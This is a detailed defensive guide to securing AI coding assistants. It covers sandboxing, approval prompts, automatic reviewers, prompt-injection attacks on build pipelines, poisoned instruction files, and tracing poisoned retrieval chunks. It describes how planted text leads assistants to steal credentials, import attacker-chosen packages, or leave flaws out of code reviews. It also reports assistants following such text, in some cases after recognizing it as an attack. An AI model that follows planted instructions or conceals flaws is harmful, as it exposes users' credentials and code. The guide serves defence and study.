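| Product and date of documentation | Limits on by default? | Outside addresses that commands can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on a developer's machine, late 2026 | No, someone has to turn the sandbox on | With the sandbox on, none until a person or an automatic reviewer approves one |
| Codex on a developer's machine, June 2026 | Yes | None |
| Codex cloud, June 2026 | Yes | None while the assistant works, though the setup step before it can download packages |
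| GitHub Copilot cloud agent, after April 2026 | Yes | GitHub's own servers and a list of package sources |

Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the project folder and a temporary folder. They can also read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials, unless someone lists those files as off limits. The sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows. If it can't start, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. An administrator can make Claude Code stop instead, and can also prevent it from retrying a blocked command outside the sandbox. A company that relies on the sandbox should do both.

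Inside the project folder, the sandbox keeps commands from changing Claude Code's settings, hooks and MCP configuration, or the editor's settings. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include the project's CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. The booking team should protect them with its own rules, one for commands and another for the file-editing tool, which works outside the sandbox.

Codex limits writes to the project and temporary folders and makes its own configuration folder read-only. By default, its web search uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of live pages. This reduces the assistant's exposure to newly planted text, but OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted. Codex cloud supplies passwords during setup and removes them before the assistant starts work. At night, the booking team could likewise download packages first, then remove the credentials and disconnect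 the network before the assistant reads any error reports.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, formerly its coding agent, runs on GitHub's servers rather than the developer's machine. Its firewall allows access to the package libraries of popular programming languages, so the agent could download the unfamiliar date package without asking anyone. GitHub says the firewall doesn't apply to MCP servers or the setup steps. When the firewall blocks a request, the pull request (the proposed change that the developer will review) shows the address and the command that tried to reach it. A reviewer who sees an unexpected address should check which documents the assistant had read. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), administrators have been able to set the firewall for all their repositories since April. Unless they do, it is set separately for each repository.

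OpenAI's own staff use stricter settings than the Codex defaults. The company doesn't let them run Codex without the sandbox. It allows connections to expected addresses, blocks known unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

The booking team should then test its settings. It can ask the assistant to write a file outside the project, read a dummy key file and fetch a harmless page from an address that isn't on the list. All three attempts should fail. The assistant has to run the commands itself, because in Claude Code the sandbox usually doesn't apply to commands the developer types.

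### Approvals

Some actions are sometimes necessary but too serious to leave to the model. The booking team might require a person's approval before the assistant does any of the following:

- installs a package that isn't on the approved list
- contacts a new address or runs a command outside the sandbox
- changes an instruction file, the assistant's settings or the build pipeline
- pushes code to a shared branch, merges it or deploys it
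- deletes data that it didn't create in the same session

Everything else can run inside the sandbox without an approval prompt. Approval prompts protect the project only if people read them, and people read them more carefully when there are fewer.

#### How well people review prompts

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration based on Codex use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. An automatic reviewer refused 7 of the 720. A person making the same decisions would have approved about 100 requests for every one they refused.

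People faced with so many requests tend to approve nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a 97% approval rate, higher than the company's earlier figure of 93%. That rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they seem to think harder about a plan than about a single command.

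Anthropic also reports an experiment that directly measured attention to permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, in each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% suggests that a team shouldn't rely on the fiftieth prompt of the day for protection.

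Frequent permission prompts also lead people to remove the limits. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had approved every command that begins with "python". Such a rule allows almost anything a program can do. OpenAI recommends approving specific commands instead, such as the one that runs the project's tests.

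#### Automatic approval

In automatic approval, a second model reviews requests in place of the developer. Anthropic calls this auto mode, and on 14 August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. Interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April, but as of June users had to turn it on.

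Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the commands that auto mode would have let through, so requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the number blocked only to 943, or 89.6%.

Attackers can do better against automatic reviewers by adapting to them. Auto mode missed 12% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, wrote to fool it, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. OpenAI's reviewer refused 99.3% of simulated prompt injections that tried to run untrusted code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. Some of the cases it let through weren't serious. OpenAI's testers also misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer should not be treated as a guarantee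 of security.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with these safeguards off, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex are more informative, because Auto-review reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Both assistants used browser tools in these tests, so the rates may differ for documents in a coding project. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

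Automatic approval changes who reviews an action but doesn't make the sandbox smaller. OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox. Auto mode approves most edits in the project folder without review, and by default lets the assistant install packages that the project already lists and push to most branches of the repository. These defaults don't enforce the booking team's rules about new packages and shared branches, so the team has to add explicit rules that require an approval prompt. Telling the assistant "don't push" in conversation is weaker, because the software may drop that message when it shortens a long session.

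Unless the team has set up another way to approve requests, current versions of Claude Code deny any request that would need approval during an unattended run, which suits the nightly job.

### Assistants in automated build pipelines

A build pipeline runs tests and other checks automatically when someone proposes a change. Many pipelines now also start a coding assistant, for example to review the change. A search of GitHub in September 2026 found about 30,300 pipeline files that used Claude Code's review software. In a public project, a stranger's proposed change may therefore start an unsupervised assistant that has access to the project's credentials.

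Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, tested this on GitHub itself. For each run, their software created a temporary repository, installed a real pipeline, submitted an outsider's contribution and checked what happened. They tried eleven attacks on five pipelines that used the coding assistants Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or Cline. Attacks succeeded with at least one model in 15 of 23 combinations of attack and pipeline, and every assistant was vulnerable to at least one serious attack. They ran each attack five times per model, and on GitHub all five results were always the same.

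The location of the planted text made a large difference. Leaving aside an attack that only ran up costs, six of nine models resisted every attack in an issue or the description of a change. But seven of the nine followed planted instruction files, which the pipeline loaded from the outsider's contribution before anyone had accepted it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both files. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both, though it too was its company's newest model in the test, so a team can't count on a newer model to fix this. Each model faced only two such attacks, so the results show a risk but are too few to estimate how often these attacks succeed.

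#### Triggers and tokens

The settings of the pipeline decided how much damage an attack could do:

- Who could start the assistant. The Cline pipeline ran whenever anyone mentioned the assistant in a comment, and an outsider could get it to reveal the names of the owner's private repositories. Limiting this trigger to members of the project would prevent strangers from starting it.
- Which secrets the trigger supplied. When an outsider proposes a change, GitHub normally withholds the repository's secrets from the pipeline. A different trigger, `pull_request_target`, supplies them. The researchers switched the Gemini pipeline to that trigger, and without the switch nobody could have stolen its Gemini key. This result therefore applies only to projects that have made the same change.
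- Where the pipeline kept its token. The step that copies the project onto the build machine saved GitHub's access token there by default, where the assistant could read it. Changing one setting, `persist-credentials`, to false prevents this.
- What the assistant could run. Removing its general commands blocked the tested thefts of credentials, but also stopped it from completing one of five harmless tasks.

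The researchers then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrived through a proposed change:

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still succeeded, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't save the token | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the assistant's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files from the contribution | 4 | 3 |
| All three of the above | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
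| All four of the above | 3 | 0 |
| Let the assistant comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |

Any project can adopt the token setting immediately, since it had no downside in these tests. Running the assistant only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they came from outsiders, but it also prevents outsiders from using it. Removing Markdown files blocks only instructions in that format, and assistants now also load configuration from other file types.

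The attacks didn't need to merge anything, which explains the last row. Some stole credentials. In others, the proposed change contained a security flaw, and the planted text led the assistant to omit the flaw from its review. A person who relied on that review could then merge the flaw.

GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run that an outsider starts. This prevents all of the attacks until the maintainer approves the run, but it adds no limits after that. The maintainer should therefore check for new instruction files before approving.

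The researchers adapted AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated tasks described earlier, for build pipelines. It classed 10 of the 14 successful attacks as safe because it didn't reproduce the saved credentials and other details of a real build machine. A team should instead test a temporary copy of its own pipeline. It should also run the test from an outsider's account. One attack worked from the repository owner's account but failed from an outsider's, because GitHub never started the job for the outsider.

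### Limits on the ingestion pipeline

The ingestion pipeline also reads strangers' text, and a single account with access to everything would undo much of the work on review and provenance. The booking team can divide the job among three accounts:

| Account | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Collector | The wiki and approved outside sites | The holding area |
| Review tool | The holding area | The index |
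| Search service | The index | Nothing |

An attacker who takes over the collector can then put a bad page in the queue but not in the index. The assistant should connect only to the search service. If it could write to the index, one poisoned document could lead it to add others, which every developer's assistant might retrieve.

Parsers, the programs that extract text from PDFs and other files, need their own sandbox. They process complicated files from strangers, and a parser bug can let a malicious file run code. The team can process each batch in a fresh container that has no network access or credentials and has limits on time and memory. The container receives the files and returns plain text. A compromised parser could still return false text, so reviewers need a way to compare the extracted text with the original.

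Retrieval should also return only documents that the person asking is allowed to read. The collector may have access to the whole wiki, including salary pages that only three of the sixty employees are allowed to open. If the search service doesn't check those permissions, any developer's assistant can retrieve the salaries. A poisoned document could then cause the assistant to search for them and include them in a ticket comment.

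The pipeline should therefore store each page's permitted readers with its chunks, and the service should remove forbidden chunks before it ranks the rest. Filtering after ranking gives worse results. If a developer is allowed to read 20% of the chunks and the search keeps the top ten before filtering, about two will remain on average, assuming that permitted and forbidden chunks are equally relevant. Permissions also change, so the service should check them against the wiki during each search or update its copy of them at least daily. The nightly job needs its own account with access to only the few pages it uses, not the account of the developer who set it up.

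### One poisoned guide and four setups

Suppose an attacker takes over a maintainer's account and poisons the migration guide, and the assistant does everything the attacker wants. Each restricted setup below removes one kind of access from the assistant and leaves the rest.

| Attempted harm | Full access | No network | No credentials | Read-only files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the private code to an outside server | Possible | Stopped | Possible | Possible |
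| Change the live website with the deployment password | Possible | Stopped | Stopped | Possible |
| Download and install a malicious package | Possible | Stopped | Possible | Stopped |
| Delete files in the developer's home folder | Possible | Possible | Possible | Stopped |
| Add a standing instruction to CLAUDE.md | Possible | Possible | Possible | Stopped |
| Write a security flaw into the booking code | Possible | Possible | Possible | Stopped |

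"No network" here applies to every tool in the session, including MCP servers, but the assistant must still exchange text with the company that runs its model. Removing credentials prevents only one of the six harms, because the private code is already in the project folder and anyone can download a public package. That harm may still be the worst for the booking company, since the deployment password gives access to the website its customers use.

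Read-only file access offers the most protection, and OpenAI's *Permissions* lists read-only as one of Codex's three built-in profiles. But an assistant with this access can't carry out the migration, only explain what to change, and a developer who copies flawed code from its answer still adds the flaw to the project. Read-only access is a good choice for asking questions about an unfamiliar repository or summarizing tickets from strangers.

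For the migration, the team can combine partial versions of these limits. It downloads the approved packages beforehand, then starts the assistant without network access or credentials. The assistant can write to the project folder, except for the instruction files and settings. This combination stops the first five harms in the table, but not the last.

### Harmful code inside the project

The sandbox has to let the assistant edit the booking code, because that is the task. The operating system can't distinguish an edit that removes a necessary line from one that corrects a mistake. If the guide's false statement about database connections misleads the assistant, it can delete the lines that close them, and it doesn't need to contact a server, use a password or leave the folder to do so. Such an edit may also skip automatic review, since both products allow ordinary changes to project files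 without it.

Code that the assistant writes in the sandbox later runs outside it. On a developer's laptop, it has the developer's access, and on the live website, it has access to customers' reservations. Running the tests in the sandbox limits what the code can do during testing, but those limits no longer apply after deployment, so the team has to find any flaws before then.

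## Check the code changes and trace a bad document back

Everything the assistant writes in the sandbox reaches the team as a proposed change, so the team can still stop a flaw before it reaches customers. If a document caused the flaw, the team also has to find that document, or it may mislead the assistant again in the next session.

### What to check in a proposed change

The reviewer should read the diff, a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code, instead of relying on the assistant's summary. In NVIDIA's test, Codex added a delay and left it out of its summary, and the assistants that Sun and colleagues tested rarely mentioned the flaws they had copied. The reviewer should check deleted lines as carefully as new ones, because a deletion may be the only sign that the migration guide's false statement about database connections misled the assistant. The reviewer should also compare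 the changed files with the request, since a request to correct an email gives the assistant no reason to change the login code.

Software can check dependencies more reliably than a tired reader. It compares every import and requirements file entry with the approved list, and stops the build if it finds an unknown name. The lock file needs the same check because it also lists the packages that other packages bring in. A developer then confirms that the unknown package exists and checks its publisher and age, as in document review, as well as who uses it and whether its name resembles that of a better-known package. These checks have to happen before anyone installs the package, because some packages run code during installation.

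The team should next run static analysis and the tests, both in a container without credentials. Static analysis will often find something. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, in which 12.1% had at least one detectable weakness, with the highest rates in Python. The assistant may have edited the tests too, so the team should first run the last approved version of the tests and then read any changes to them.

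Changes to instruction files and build settings should also need a named owner's approval, which GitHub and GitLab can enforce for chosen files. The booking team would require this approval for AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, the assistant's and editor's settings, the build pipeline, the approved package list and the file that names the owners. The team needs at least two owners so that nobody approves their own change, and the assistant's account can't be one of them.

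### Why instruction files need an owner

A line in a committed instruction file can affect code that nobody has written yet, whereas a flaw in a function affects only the programs that use it. Every developer who updates their copy of the project receives the line, and their assistants load it in each new session. If the booking team's eight developers each start five sessions a day, a line added on Monday morning and removed on Friday evening reaches 8 × 5 × 5 = 200 sessions. Removing the line doesn't correct the code written in those sessions.

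Wang and colleagues measured how often such a line introduces an unwanted package. They planted a line in an instruction file that directed assistants to replace a well-known Python package, such as NumPy, with another, and then gave the assistants ordinary programming tasks. The replacements were harmless and came from a private server. They tested eight assistants, 13 models and ten packages, and every assistant worked without asking for approval.

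The table shows simple averages over five packages for tasks that involved writing a new program. The last column counts only tasks in which the assistant's code ran successfully without the planted direction.

| Assistant | Model | Code imported the unwanted package | Code also ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Five open models | 79% | 68% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 76% | 74% |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83% | 49% |
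| Cursor | Composer 2.5 | 88% | 87% |
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 84% | 83% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 43% |

The researchers tuned the planted text to each of the five open models but not to the other models, so the first row isn't directly comparable with the rest.

Claude Code's final code makes it look more resistant than it was. It initially followed the direction in 60 of its 87 NumPy tasks, but the unwanted package ended up in working code in only 27. In three of those 27, it had recognized the direction as an attack and followed it anyway. In the other 33, it wrote the import, got an error because the package wasn't installed, and went back to NumPy. It refused in 16 tasks and silently ignored the direction in 11. A reviewer who reads only the diff won't see abandoned attempts like these, so the team should also search session logs for unknown package names.

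On 43 tasks that changed several files in existing projects, the import rate was only 19%. Much of the booking team's work is of this kind, so the rates in the table probably overstate the team's risk. But a better model may not reduce that risk. Among the models tested in OpenHands, those that completed more tasks tended to follow the planted direction more often, perhaps because they follow instruction files more faithfully.

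The only defences in the study were the detectors described earlier, and even the best missed a fifth of the poisoned files. A check against a list of approved packages can flag an unlisted name without recognizing the planted text, and every successful attack in the study depended on importing an unlisted package.

### What human and AI reviewers miss

Most evidence on code reviewers concerns ordinary security flaws, so it gives only a rough idea of how often reviewers would catch a planted package or an added line in an instruction file.

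*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used Semgrep, a static analysis tool, to check AI-written changes that dealt with security. In the accepted changes from Codex, Semgrep found 29 instances of path traversal, a flaw that lets a request reach files outside the intended folder. It found no flaws in the rejected changes, so people had apparently rejected those for other reasons.

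Developers also overlook flaws in code they have just worked on. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) gave 44 professional developers tasks that used security functions, with and without GitHub Copilot. They knew security would count, but none produced a fully secure solution either way, and many didn't realize theirs was insecure. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one but were more likely to believe it was secure.

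AI reviewers don't reliably catch security flaws. Amro and Alalfi (2025) found in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* that Copilot frequently missed serious flaws, including SQL injection, and commented mostly on style and spelling. That was more than a year ago, and newer models may do better. When Sun and colleagues had newer models review code the models had written, they found most of the copied flaws. According to Anthropic's *Automated Security Reviews in Claude Code*, the company's review command checks for common flaws and for known issues in third-party packages. The check for known issues would miss a malicious package that nobody has reported yet.

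An AI reviewer reads the same untrusted text as the assistant that wrote the code. In the build-pipeline attacks that Isbarov and colleagues tested, planted text led some reviewing assistants to leave a flaw out of their reports. Anthropic warns that its *claude-code-security-review*, which reviews proposed changes on GitHub, isn't hardened against prompt injection and should only be used on trusted changes. But a change from a trusted colleague can contain untrusted text if their assistant copied a comment from a poisoned document.

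The AI reviewer should therefore have no tools and should load its instruction files from the last approved version of the project, not from the change under review. It also shouldn't search the team's index, because it could retrieve the same false statement about database connections and conclude that the assistant was right to delete the lines.

### What the team must already have logged

Ordinary logs may not contain enough to identify a bad document. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a case with GPT-Researcher, an application that researches a question and writes a report. The log recorded the task, the research plan, the web pages visited and the requests to the model. An analyst could use it to trace the problem to the knowledge base, but not to a specific file. The log didn't record which function calls had loaded content, which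 left 1,518 candidate calls in the source code. One extra log line just before the application loaded each document would have identified the file.

Cai and colleagues built a tool that narrows down such candidates, and it found the entry point in all eight of their test incidents. It works on applications whose own code fixes the order of the steps. Coding assistants choose their next step as they go, so the booking team can't rely on it and needs to log more from the start:

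| What to log | What it tells the team later |
|---|---|
| The request, developer, time, model and assistant version | What the developer actually asked for |
| The identifier, rank and hash of each chunk the search returned | Which documents the search found |
| The chunks that entered the prompt, with their exact text and position | What the model read |
| Full copies of tickets, web pages and other live text | What a source contained at the time, even if it has changed |
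| Each tool call with its arguments and result | What the assistant did, and in what order |
| The hash of every instruction file loaded | Which sessions had a bad line |
| The session's number in each commit message | Which code came from which session |

In *Needle-in-RAG*, Cui and Liu (2026) also log the chunks a search retrieves separately from the chunks included in the prompt. If a search returns ten chunks and only four reach the model, the other six can't have influenced what it wrote.

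The team can delete the full prompts after a month but keep the identifiers and hashes for a year, and recover the text from an archive of approved chunks. The assistant shouldn't be able to edit any of these logs.

The assistant's explanation of its actions is weak evidence. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of forensic work on tool logs, points out that a log can establish what the agent submitted and what came back, while an explanation records only what the agent said.

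### Tracing an output to a document

A package name is easy to trace with a text search of the log. Tracing is harder when several documents could explain an output. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) divides methods for this harder case into those that examine passages in the prompt and those that look for the responsible documents.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which it describes as the first traceback system for RAG. The system starts with a question and the wrong answer a user reported. It retrieves the five texts closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one promotes that answer. It then removes the texts it flags and searches again, until it has found five harmless texts.

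In tests with three attacks on three collections of factual questions, RAGForensics classified at least 97.4% of texts correctly. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless ones. It can also show when no document is to blame, because a wrong answer that persists without the suspected texts probably came from the model itself. But RAGForensics works only against attacks that aim for one particular answer, not those meant to cause random errors.

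In a later paper, *Who Taught the Lie?*, the same group (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found a more serious weakness when they tested RAGForensics on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On two collections, it missed between 54% and 87% of the poisoned texts because instructions in those texts misled the model judging them.

Their new system, RAGOrigin, gives each candidate text u a score:

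RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

ES is the text's vector similarity to the question. SC measures how well a language model can predict the question from the text, and GC does the same for the wrong answer. The software puts all three on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the candidates, and averages them to get the text's score. A poisoned text with values of 1.2, 0.9 and 2.1 would score 1.4, while a harmless text on the same subject with 1.0, 0.8 and −0.9 would score 0.3. The software then splits the candidates into two groups by score and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

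Across five collections, RAGOrigin missed at most about 1% of poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent. At a 3% false-alarm rate, checking 30 candidates produces about one false alarm, far fewer than scanning the whole index would. However, splitting the candidates into two groups always produces suspects, even if no document is poisoned, so a person still has to confirm the result.

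Both systems need to know the wrong answer. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a method that doesn't, and reports that it was faster and more accurate than RAGForensics.

Cui and Liu trace a wrong answer to specific words within a chunk. Their software masks one chunk at a time, reruns the model and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. It then repeats this with sentences and phrases inside the chunk that had the most effect. A team can then correct one sentence and keep the rest of a useful page. Depending on the attack, up to 13% of the characters the software marked were harmless on one collection, and up to 23% on a noisier one.

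All these tests used factual questions, not code. An unwanted import is like a wrong answer in that it contains a name to search for. Deleted lines leave no such name, but the booking team can still mask each chunk in turn and see whether the assistant deletes the lines again.

*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attacks on tool-using agents by working backwards through the log from a suspicious tool call. In 94% of cases, it found where the planted text had entered, even with the attacks mixed in among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. It needs a record of the model's reasoning as well as the requests and tool calls. It also goes back only as far as the latest user request, so it might trace a bad command to a line in CLAUDE.md but not to the document that led an earlier session to add that line.

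### From a suspicious import to a forum post

Suppose a developer on the booking team asks the assistant to correct the time zone in confirmation emails. The dependency check stops the build because the diff imports `example-zones`, which isn't on the approved list. The package is five weeks old, and its publisher has released no others.

The team searches the session's log for the name. It isn't in the developer's request. It first appears in a chunk from a wiki page about time zones, and the assistant writes the import two tool calls later. The chunk may be the source, but the model could have generated the name without it. The team therefore reruns the request in an isolated copy of the project, ten times with the chunk and ten times with it masked. The import appears in eight runs with the chunk and in none without it. If the chunk had no effect, a gap that large would occur in fewer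 than one in a thousand such tests.

The chunk's provenance record shows which page it came from and which employee saved that page. The employee had copied the advice from a public forum, so the forum post is the original source, and its author may also have published the package. Two developers had approved the page without looking up the package.

#### Removing the document

The team saves the page and the logs as evidence, then withdraws the page's approval so no new session receives it. It deletes the chunks, their vectors, any summaries another model wrote and any cached search results. It corrects the wiki page, or the next nightly indexing would put the text back in the review queue. It also adds a note to the backups, because restoring one could bring the chunks back.

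The team then repeats the original search, because once the first text is gone, another planted text can take its place. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker may have planted several texts, and that some may rank just below the ones that reached the prompt. Searching the whole index for the package name and for other text from the same forum may find more planted texts.

#### Finding the affected code

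According to the retrieval log, searches in 23 sessions returned the chunk, and it entered the prompt in 17 of them. Nine of those 17 sessions led to commits. The team reads the changes from all nine, because the page may have had effects other than the import. Three sets of changes contain the import. Two are still waiting for review, but a developer merged the third before the team introduced its dependency check.

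After that merge, the project's own code could spread the package. Eleven later sessions read the merged file without retrieving the wiki page, and one of them copied the import into another service. The team would have missed these sessions if it had searched only for the chunk's identifier. It has to treat each affected file as another suspect document and repeat the search until it finds no more affected files.

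#### Credentials and notification

The package ran on two laptops and the build machine. As soon as the team knows this, it should disconnect all three machines and revoke every credential they could reach, without waiting for the trace to finish. Credentials that give access to the live website come first. The build machine can reach few credentials because the assistant's access is limited, but the laptops also hold the developers' own passwords. The team should issue the replacements from a clean computer and rebuild all three machines, because removing the import doesn't uninstall the package or undo anything it changed. The proxy's records may show whether the machines sent data to an unfamiliar address.

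The team reports the post to the forum and the package to the public package library, so that both can protect other users. If the package could have reached customers' reservations, the company may also have to inform a regulator and the customers. Finally, the team adds a package lookup to its document review and adds a copy of the page to its regular tests, with a harmless marker in place of the package name.
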